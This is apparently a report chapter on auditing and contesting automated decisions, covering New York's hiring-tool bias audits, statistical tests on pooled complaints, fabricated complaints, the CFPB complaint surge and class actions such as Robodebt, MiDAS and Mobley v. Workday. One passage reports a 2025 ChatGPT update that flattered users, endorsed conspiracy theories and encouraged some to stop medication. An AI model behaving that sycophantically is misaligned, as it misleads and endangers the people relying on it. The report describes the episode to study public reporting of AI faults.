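Some legally required audits do not involve re-deciding cases. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors check whether platforms comply with the law, and in New York City they compare how often hiring software selects people from different groups.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the city's example, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. By a common rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

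These ratios do not show how often the tool is wrong. If it rejected good applicants at the same rate in every group, every ratio could be 1.00. This kind of audit could also miss the benefits agency's faulty data match if the match affected all groups equally.

Small groups are also a problem. The city's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish its size and selection rate and justify the omission. Leaving a group out avoids a misleading number, but the audit then cannot detect bias against that group. The rules do not require auditors to collect more data on small groups.

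The biggest gap comes after the audit. According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on the results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. Employers must tell applicants how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but they do not have to offer one. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that New York's system established procedural compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms.

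A rejected applicant learns little from the published numbers. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that the law had limited benefit for ordinary job seekers because of problems with accessibility and usability. It also questioned how much discretion such laws should give the companies they regulate. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

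*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to find the individual decisions behind a bad ratio. The method changes an applicant's protected characteristics, such as sex or race, and their close proxies to those of the advantaged group, then runs the tool again. If a rejection turns into a selection, a person should review the case. In a test on census data about income, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed in this sense, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

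That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Barach uses the same rerun both to define a biased decision and to detect one. The data also did not come from real hiring decisions. Still, an employer could run the test cheaply on every applicant, and it would give a rejected person something specific to contest. The test would not find errors unrelated to protected characteristics, such as a false employment record.

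The city has weakly enforced even the law's modest requirements. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

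The department did not choose the 32 companies at random. It took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review therefore did not cover employers who used a tool but published no audit. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had relied mainly on complaints, and most of the test complaints had been misrouted.

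The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of published audits. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and was generally enforcing the laws it oversees more aggressively, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). But it had declined the recommendation to look for violations nobody had complained about, which is how it would find employers that never had their tools audited.

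## Can pooled complaints reveal a fault if some are fabricated?

Between annual audits, the benefits agency can use error monitoring to check the complaints it receives for signs of a new fault. But unlike an auditor's sample, complaints come only from people who choose to complain, and one person can use AI to send them in the names of many others.

### Testing each report as it arrives

A statistical test for this kind of data comes from Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They start with a population whose make-up the administrator knows, such as everyone who applied to one bank for a loan. Let *μ*⁰ be a group's share of that population and *μ* its share of the reports of harm. The administrator chooses a factor β greater than 1 and, for each group, tests the null hypothesis

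*μ* < β*μ*⁰

against the alternative

*μ* > β*μ*⁰.

If a group makes up 10% of the people the agency refused and β is 1.75, the test flags the group once there is strong evidence that it accounts for more than 17.5% of reports.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because the administrator wants to check the result after every report. Each check is another chance for the reports to cross the test's threshold by luck, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes very likely. Dai and colleagues compared three tests designed for repeated checking and found that the one working like a series of bets best balanced speed and reliability.

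An imaginary gambler starts with $1 for each group and, before every report, bets some of that money that the report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's true share is exactly 17.5%. With a medium-sized bet, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4125, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9125. The gambler breaks even on average, because 0.175 × 1.4125 + 0.825 × 0.9125 = 1. If the true share is lower, the gambler loses on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the null hypothesis. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville limits the chance of a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is true, the fortune has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The gambler also bets more on groups that have appeared often in earlier reports.

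With ten groups, the administrator can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10% by waiting until a fortune reaches $100. This takes less time than one might expect, because the fortune grows exponentially when a group is overrepresented.

### What a flagged group has in common

The members of a flagged group may suffer more errors, or they may just complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the ratio of reports to harms, written *ρ*<sub>G</sub> for the group and *ρ* for the whole population. By Bayes' rule,

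*μ* / *μ*⁰ = (*ρ*<sub>G</sub> / *ρ*) × *RR*,

where *RR*, the relative risk, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most *b* times the average, then a correctly flagged group has

*RR* ≥ β / *b*.

In their example, no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average, so *b* = 1.25. A group flagged at β = 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. The administrator cannot determine *b* from the complaints alone, and has to assume a value or find other evidence.

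Honest but mistaken complaints can also hide a fault. Suppose the faulty data match affects only claimants whose records come from one payroll company, and this group accounts for 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 refusals. All 3,000 errors from the match fall on the group, along with 200 of the 2,000 case-specific errors, so 32% of its refusals are wrong, 6.4 times the average rate. If 20% of wrongly refused people and 5% of correctly refused people complain, the agency receives 5,750 complaints, 980 of them from this group. The group accounts for 17% of complaints, 1.7 times its share of refusals, so a test with β = 1.75 would miss a serious fault. A β of 1.2 could catch it, but would also flag groups that are only somewhat more inclined to complain.

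The agency also has to think of dividing claimants by payroll company. Groups do not have to be demographic, and Dai and colleagues suggest testing for a bad batch of medicine in the same way. But if a fault affects every group equally, complaints will increase without any group's share changing. Vaccine regulators usually compare the number of reports with historical rates, which can catch such a fault, but this is less useful if AI has recently made complaining much easier.

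### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues first tried their method on a known side effect of COVID-19 vaccines, an increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in young men. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The researchers took the myocarditis reports in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

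The order of the reports made some difference. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles. The researchers also knew in advance which side effect to look for, although doctors' case studies in early 2021 might have led a real administrator to look for it too.

In the harder mortgage test, no applicants had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports from 2019 data on about 183,000 people who had applied to three of the largest US lenders. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted applicants as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the results of the betting test under three assumptions about who complains. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, and the relative risk is the true value for the first group flagged.

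| Refused applicants who complain | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All of them | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when the people with the weakest grounds complained most, the flagged groups had suffered more of these refusals. One of the faster tests was less reliable. At β = 1.6, with mostly poorer applicants complaining, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, compared with 1,688 for the betting test. But the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, compared with 1.71 for those the betting test flagged.

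A healthy debt ratio does not entitle anyone to a loan, so these results show a disparity but not necessarily wrongful refusals. In the simulation, every complaint came from a real applicant whom a lender had refused, so none were fabricated.

### Inventing a fault or hiding one

Suppose the benefits agency has received 1,000 honest complaints, 100 of them from a group that makes up 10% of refused claimants. Nothing is unusual about this group. If an adversary adds *f* fabricated complaints in the names of its members, its share becomes

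(100 + *f*) / (1,000 + *f*).

This reaches 17.5%, or 1.75 times the expected share, when *f* is about 91. The formula for relative risk still holds, but the group's ratio of reports to harms is now 1.75 times the average, so *b* is 1.75 instead of the assumed 1.25. We can therefore conclude only that the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.75 = 1, and a relative risk of 1 would mean no excess.

An adversary can also hide a real fault by fabricating complaints from people outside the affected group. If 175 of the 1,000 honest complaints come from the group, adding 750 fabricated ones lowers the group's share to 10%. Hiding the fault from a test with β = 1.4 takes only about 250, because the share then falls to 14%. A contractor that supplied the faulty software would have a motive to do this.

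These counts ignore the test's safety margin. If the group's share were only just above 17.5%, the gambler's fortune would hardly grow, and the test might never raise an alarm. With ten groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, an adversary would need about 140 fabricated complaints on top of the 1,000 honest ones to trigger an alarm, even if the gambler had picked the best fixed bet in advance. The margin helps someone hiding a fault, so fewer than 250 fabricated complaints might be enough.

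An adversary can also exploit timing. If the first 14 complaints the agency receives all come from one group, a gambler making the medium-sized bets described above already has more than $100. The limit on false alarms assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people, and a coordinated campaign violates that assumption.

Language models make it easy to write 91 complaints, or 750. But nobody receives a benefit just because an alarm is raised, so a capable adversary gains less from an alarm than from a successful appeal, as long as the agency investigates before it changes anything. The agency could, for example, re-examine a random sample of the group's refusals. Reviewing 278 of them at $200 each would cost about $56,000. The agency can afford that once, but if alarms are raised every month, staff may start ignoring them, which would also help anyone trying to hide a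 real fault.

### Checking complaints against records

The agency can make fabrication harder by tying each complaint to a real decision. Claimants would log in and choose the decision they are complaining about, and they could report each decision only once. An adversary could no longer invent claimants and would need the cooperation or login details of 91 real ones.

That is still possible in a group with 10,000 refusals. It could even happen without a conspiracy if many claimants use the same AI assistant and it files a complaint after every refusal. Those complaints would at least concern real decisions that the agency can look up. Requiring a login also deters some honest people, such as those who fear retaliation or have no phone.

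Another defence is to check a random sample of the complaints. In the example, 91 of the 191 complaints from the flagged group are fabricated. If a caseworker contacts ten of the supposed complainants, the chance that all ten complaints are genuine is less than 0.2%. Contacting about 65 would show what share is genuine to within about ten percentage points, and the agency could reduce the group's count accordingly. To detect a hidden fault, the agency would also have to check complaints from outside the group.

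Asking people whether they sent a complaint takes little work, but it does not show whether the refusal was wrong. That requires a full review, which takes as much work as reviewing a decision in an audit. An agency willing to do full reviews could ignore complaints and review a sample of all its decisions instead, but it would lose whatever complainants know about faults its auditors have not thought of.

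### Problems nobody thought to sample for

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that reports from the public can reveal "unknown unknowns". Under its proposal, people report their experiences with one AI system, an administrator looks for patterns over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they reveal little about how any one system behaves.

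The main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before the release, and it had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

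OpenAI had no formal system for pooling these complaints. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served this purpose by showing that many people had noticed the same problem. This worked partly because the problem affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that seemed to have developed over long conversations with ChatGPT. Those posts led to articles in national magazines, but not to a comparable public response from OpenAI. The researchers speculate that Reddit was worse at showing how common this second problem was, though they also think it was harder to fix than a bad update.

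A benefits agency could learn from complaints in a similar way. If 40 claimants describe the care arrangement the form leaves out, someone who sorts the complaints by topic may notice the omission. Dai and colleagues mention a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes. Grouping similar comments revealed types of error that could affect patient safety.

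A topic found this way is only grounds for suspicion. The betting test's limit on false alarms doesn't apply, because that test needs groups defined in advance. The agency could define the new group and test it on later complaints, or look for the same circumstances in a sample of old files. An adversary can also plant a topic by having a language model tell the same story in 40 different ways. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game such systems, and give the example of review bombing, where a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews. They think only a real system will show how serious the problem is.

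### The surge at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) already faces this problem on a very large scale. It forwards complaints about financial companies to those companies, which must respond, normally within 15 days. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. In 2025, 88% were about credit or other consumer reports, mostly those of the three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

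The bureau attributes the increase in complaints partly to people who complain repeatedly, social media influencers who encourage complaints, and credit repair firms, which charge customers for trying to remove bad entries from their credit records. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) adds that language models and AI agents complicate matters further. In March 2026 the CFPB wrote that these technologies "empower bad actors to flood the system". It has not estimated how many complaints involve AI. The number of complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started the increase.

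It is also unclear how many complaints are fabricated. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, roughly 8% of those the CFPB had sent them. But this count includes complaints from customers suspected of defrauding the company in some other way, and one credit bureau returned more than 90% of the total. The three credit bureaus probably receive many of the same complaints, because people can complain about up to four companies at once, so such a large difference suggests that the bureaus classify complaints differently.

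Many complaints also succeeded. In a statement about its complaint system, the CFPB reported that the three credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Such relief usually means the bureau changed something in a person's credit report. Some of the entries must have been wrong, but a bureau may also delete a correct entry because that is cheaper than investigating it. The CFPB says some new businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

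The surge in complaints about credit and consumer reports has diluted other complaints much as an adversary might. Complaints about all other products rose from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to 830,000 in 2025, but their share of the total fell from 56% to 12%. If the CFPB monitored each product's share of all complaints, complaints about a product could appear to be falling when they had quadrupled. The CFPB can avoid this by analysing each product separately.

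The data also show that assuming a small value for *b* is risky. Georgia has about 3% of the US population but sent 8% of the complaints in 2025, 2.4 times its share. A test with β = 1.75 would flag the state, and anyone who assumed *b* was 1.25 would conclude that Georgians suffer at least 40% more harm than average. They may, but credit repair firms may also be more active there, and the same person can complain several times.

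The CFPB now says it cannot rely on the complaints to reflect "actual market conditions or actual consumer experiences". PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports several changes that the CFPB described on 24 June 2026. People who create an account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone complaining for someone else must say so. The CFPB also plans to check addresses. It tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining, and is considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from people who have not done so.

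Notices about that last requirement went live on 4 February, according to NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objected that people had to agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements" before they could get help, even if their complaint was not about a credit report. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reported that the credit bureaus' trade group had asked for a prominent notice, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number. These may be sensible defences against fabrication, but the bureaus also benefit if fewer people complain.

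Checking a complaint also depends on who keeps the records. About 90% of people who complained about a credit bureau told the CFPB that they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate roughly matched the share of consumers who said they had tried. Either many people were wrong about having filed a dispute with Equifax or TransUnion, or those companies' records are incomplete. If a company can reject complaints because it has no record of an earlier dispute, poor record-keeping will make its service look better.

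In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing people's descriptions of their problems, which it had published with their consent for more than a decade. It called them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", according to *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026). That is a good reason not to use complaints to estimate how common a problem is, but a weaker reason to withhold them from people looking for new problems. Jacobs, a reporter at ProPublica, had repeatedly used the descriptions to investigate companies, and writes that they also helped federal investigators and regulators spot problems. Dai and colleagues, however, knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had come from analysing the complaints together, and blamed the CFPB's focus on resolving each one separately. The CFPB can still read the descriptions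 itself, but outside researchers can no longer search new ones for faults it has missed.

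## When can a group challenge the rule instead of each result?

When error monitoring raises an alarm, the benefits agency is free to investigate the faulty data match or to dismiss the complaints as unreliable and carry on. In a class challenge, the people affected ask a judge or tribunal to rule on the fault, and the agency has to obey the ruling.

### What the members must have in common

Usually one or a few people sue in their own names and ask to represent everyone in the same position. In a US federal court, a judge then decides whether to certify the class, checking that the members share a question of law or fact, that the representative's claim is typical of theirs, and that the representative and the lawyers will protect their interests. If the class wants money, members normally receive notice and can opt out. The ruling binds everyone who stays in, win or lose. The court can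 order a change to the practice, a payment, or both.

The 3,000 claimants with a stranger's wages on file would make a good class. They share the question of whether the agency may refuse a claim because of wages it matched by name alone, and one answer settles it for all of them, including those who never thought of appealing. The other 2,000 wrongly refused people share no such question, because a judge who learns that one of them lost a job after the last payroll update knows nothing more about the next claimant.

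Lawyers can sometimes find a common question in errors that look specific to each case. If the agency's form has no space for an unusual care arrangement, carers could challenge the form together. But winning would only give each of them a chance to prove their own arrangement.

Even the data match might require some case-by-case review. Suppose it put a stranger's wages on the files of 4,000 refused claimants, and 1,000 of them were ineligible for other reasons. A court could forbid the match for everyone at once, but the agency would still have to decide all 4,000 claims again to find the 3,000 people it should have paid.

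In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the company together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions largely at their own discretion, and the majority saw no common reason behind them. To sue together, a group needs a common question whose answer resolves a central issue in every claim "in one stroke". A group can much more easily challenge software that treats everyone alike than the decisions of thousands of managers. The Court repeated an earlier remark that every applicant harmed by a biased test could sue as a class.

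*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved a fault similar to the one in the running example. A credit bureau compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and labelled innocent people as possible matches. The class had 8,185 members, all with the same complaint about the method. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses, because it found that the label had caused the others no concrete harm.

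### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a class can achieve after individual appeals fail to change a rule. From 2016, the national benefits agency used software to look for people it had overpaid. The software compared each person's yearly income in tax office records with the earnings they had reported every fortnight. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

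This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, so the software attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when they had no work. Even if they reported their income honestly, they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Some people appealed and won, but the government could protect the rule by giving way to each person who challenged it. In 2017, Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his rulings or change the software. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few other claimants could learn of them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal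 Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on the method.

A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Lawyers had filed a class action a few days earlier. In May 2020 the government promised refunds, and that November it settled the class action on the day the trial was due to begin. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

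The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 400,000 people. That comes to about A$280 each, roughly the interest they might have earned. Class members whose debts were not based on averaging received nothing from the settlement. The class action was not the only cause of the refunds, because Amato's case had already exposed the legal problem.

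In 2023, a royal commission reported that, before the scheme began, officials had received advice that averaging would need a change in the law. Lawyers for the class used the new evidence to try to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025, nine years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan began using its MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread wages evenly over weeks when the person had not worked. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer in time, the software could treat this as evidence of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages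 and tax refunds.

Claimants could appeal, normally within 30 days, but many learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, long after the deadline. The appeal process could not separate good cases from bad ones when people with good cases did not know they had lost.

A union and several claimants sued in federal court in 2015. In a settlement in early 2017, the state agreed to review its fraud findings. The review covered 62,784 findings, including the 40,195 that the software had made on its own. The state reversed about 70% of the total and refunded roughly $21 million. People did not have to appeal to have their cases reviewed.

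Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants filed a separate class action in Michigan's courts in September 2015. The state first argued that they had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019. The state then argued that people could not claim damages from it for this kind of constitutional violation, and the court rejected that too, by four votes to three, in July 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The class covered only people whose money the state had seized, so someone MiDAS had falsely accused who had paid nothing could get the accusation removed but had no share in the settlement.

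In both countries the group action corrected far more decisions than individual appeals had, but it came after years of debts and seizures. Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) and found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat implementing the promised changes as a separate stage, because pressure has to continue after the first victory. Most of their cases are prominent and well documented, so the study cannot show how often such challenges succeed overall.

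### Is one AI tool one policy?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of a class challenge to AI hiring software. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and says every employer rejected him. He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a "collective action", which each person must opt in to join. She reasoned in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that using one AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants amounts to a unified policy. Applicants can therefore try to prove together that the policy disadvantages people over 40, even though their qualifications differ and employers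 give the tool different weight. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to withhold notice from them.

This early ruling applied a low standard of proof, and its only direct effect was to let people receive notice and join. More than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026, Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

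Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three different features, which two companies built from different data and each employer configured for itself. It also says there is no evidence that the tools ever scored most of the people who joined. According to Workday, applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

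If that is right, many members do not share the supposed cause of their rejection. But applicants cannot see whether a tool scored them, and they depend on Workday and its customers for the records. The records Workday disclosed do not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

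### The promise behind a denial

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case found a common question in the insurer's contract. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that stood out in the inspector general's figures on nursing care, developed nH Predict to estimate how long patients need care after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation in 2022. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, and his estate sued in November 2023.

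*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges patients won about 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure is a success rate on appeal, not the tool's error rate, though people often quote it as one. The 0.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 18% of nursing facility denials that patients of 19 large insurers appealed in June 2024, but the two figures may count different things.

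The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. All members can ask whether the company kept that promise, and the answer does not depend on how much care each patient needed.

The choice of question affects what members could win. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes to measure the loss by how much all members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. Lawyers can calculate that for a whole class far more easily than they can determine which patients needed another week of care. But a patient who spent their savings on a nursing home might then receive little more than a member who never fell ill. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose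 damages for the broken coverage terms.

The lawsuit has already produced information that an individual appeal would be unlikely to uncover. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its intended benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order covers evidence about the whole proposed class, but UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code.

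But progress is slow. On 1 September 2026, the judge let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Almost three years after the complaint, Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, contains no motion to certify the class.

A class can also fail because nobody can identify its members. In March 2026, another judge in Minnesota refused to certify a class of patients who said a UnitedHealth company had not fully covered HIV prevention. Their expert had tried to infer from billing data why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge found this unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). The benefits agency would avoid that problem only if its data-matching software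 kept a log.

### Group proceedings inside agencies

A group can sometimes bring its challenge to an agency instead of an ordinary court. In *Inside the Agency Class Action* (2017), Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Adam Zimmerman studied three US programmes that handle claims in groups. They found that grouping helps agencies pool information about recurring problems, treat similar people alike and attract better legal and expert help. They also warned that an efficient group procedure can attract so many new claims that the backlog grows.

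One of the three was the US programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. About 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The programme heard six test cases on two scientific theories and rejected all six in 2009 and 2010. Testing those theories took years of expert testimony that no single family could easily have paid for. Other families could still present their own evidence, but the claims failed together because the evidence did not support the theories they shared.

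Another was the procedure for US government employees who complain of discrimination. A group of about 130,000 injured postal workers won a ruling that the Postal Service had discriminated against them through a scheme to reassess their jobs. More than 28,000 then filed individual claims for compensation, and the Postal Service disputed most of them. Because of the ruling, the workers didn't have to prove in each claim that the scheme was unlawful, but each still had to show how it had harmed them.

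*Monk v. Shulkin* (2017) opened a similar route for veterans. Conley Monk wanted to represent veterans who had waited more than a year for a decision on their disability appeals. A federal appeals court held that the specialised court for veterans' claims could hear class actions, a power that court had long denied having. In 2018 the veterans' court refused to certify Monk's own class because the delays had different causes. The following year it certified a narrower class of veterans who had been stuck for at least 18 months at the same stage. Because they shared the same delay, a single order could fix it, and the court ordered the department to act on their appeals within 120 days.

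### The Medicare appeals backlog

Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman's third programme is the closest precedent for replacing individual appeals with bulk methods, though it involved no generative AI. Around 2010, the US government expanded its use of private contractors to find improper Medicare payments to hospitals and other providers. The contractors kept a share of what they recovered. Hospitals appealed so often that cases before Medicare's administrative judges rose from about 60,000 in 2011 to more than 384,000 in 2013. By 2014, over 800,000 were pending. The judges were supposed to decide each case within 90 days but could finish only about 72,000 a year, so the backlog was more than ten years of work.

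Most of these appeals were not frivolous. The health department's inspector general found that in 2010 the judges decided fully in favour of the appellant in 56% of all cases and in 72% of those brought by hospitals. But a few organisations appealed routinely, and 96 frequent filers brought nearly a third of that year's cases.

Medicare responded by suspending the assignment of most new provider appeals to judges while continuing to give patients' appeals priority. In 2014 it offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped their pending appeals about certain short hospital stays. More than 1,900 hospitals accepted, and Medicare paid about $1.3 billion to close roughly 300,000 claims. It limited the offer to stays that began before October 2013, so hospitals could not profit by filing new appeals after hearing about it.

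Medicare also began a pilot in statistical sampling. A provider with many similar claims could ask a judge to decide a random sample and apply the result to the rest. If the judge allowed 60% of the sampled amount, the provider would receive about 60% of the total. Few providers volunteered. The American Hospital Association had sued over the delays, and in 2018 a federal judge set annual targets for clearing the backlog by the end of the 2022 fiscal year. Medicare nearly eliminated the backlog by then, helped by the settlements, more money from Congress and more judges. It had also restrained the contractors, which reduced the number of new disputes.

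The bulk methods suited hospitals because one organisation owned thousands of claims. Overpayments on some claims offset underpayments on others, and only the total mattered. When thousands of separate people each receive a flat payment, one person's overpayment does not make up for another's underpayment. Medicare kept individual appeals for patients, and an agency that cites Medicare as a reason to abolish such appeals would have to explain why.

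### Can a court decide claims by sample?

In 1990, Judge Robert Parker faced more than 2,000 asbestos cases against several companies in Texas. He held trials on damages in 160 of them, sorted by disease, and planned to give each remaining plaintiff the average award for their disease. An appeals court rejected the plan in 1998.

Robert Bone defended sampling in some cases in *Statistical Adjudication* (1993). He argued that the right to one's own day in court cannot rule out sampling when courts have too few hours for everyone, because insisting on full trials makes some people wait for years, and that delay harms them too. Courts then have to decide how to allocate a limited number of hearings. People with above-average claims have the strongest complaint, because they lose money so that others can be paid sooner.

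Averages can even be more accurate than trials. If *V*<sub>c</sub> measures how much the true values of claims vary, and *V*<sub>j</sub> how much juries' awards would vary for the same claim, an unbiased trial has an average squared error of *V*<sub>j</sub>. Paying everyone the average from a large sample has an error of about *V*<sub>c</sub>. The average is therefore better on this measure when

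*V*<sub>c</sub> < *V*<sub>j</sub>,

meaning that the claims differ less than the juries do.

But this measure can recommend something absurd. At the benefits agency, 5% of refused claimants are owed $1,000 and the others nothing, so paying everyone the average means sending each of them $50. The average squared error is

0.95 × 50² + 0.05 × 950² = 47,500.

If reviewers instead examine every case, miss 20% of wrongful refusals and wrongly reverse 10% of correct ones, the figure is 105,000. The $50 payments do better on this measure, although nobody receives the right amount.

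The table shows how much depends on choosing a group whose members really are alike. The second group is the 10,000 refused claimants who share a payroll company, described in the discussion of complaints.

| Group that receives the average | Wrongly refused | Payment to each person | Shortfall per wrongly refused person | Total paid to people not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 victims of the faulty match | 100% | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
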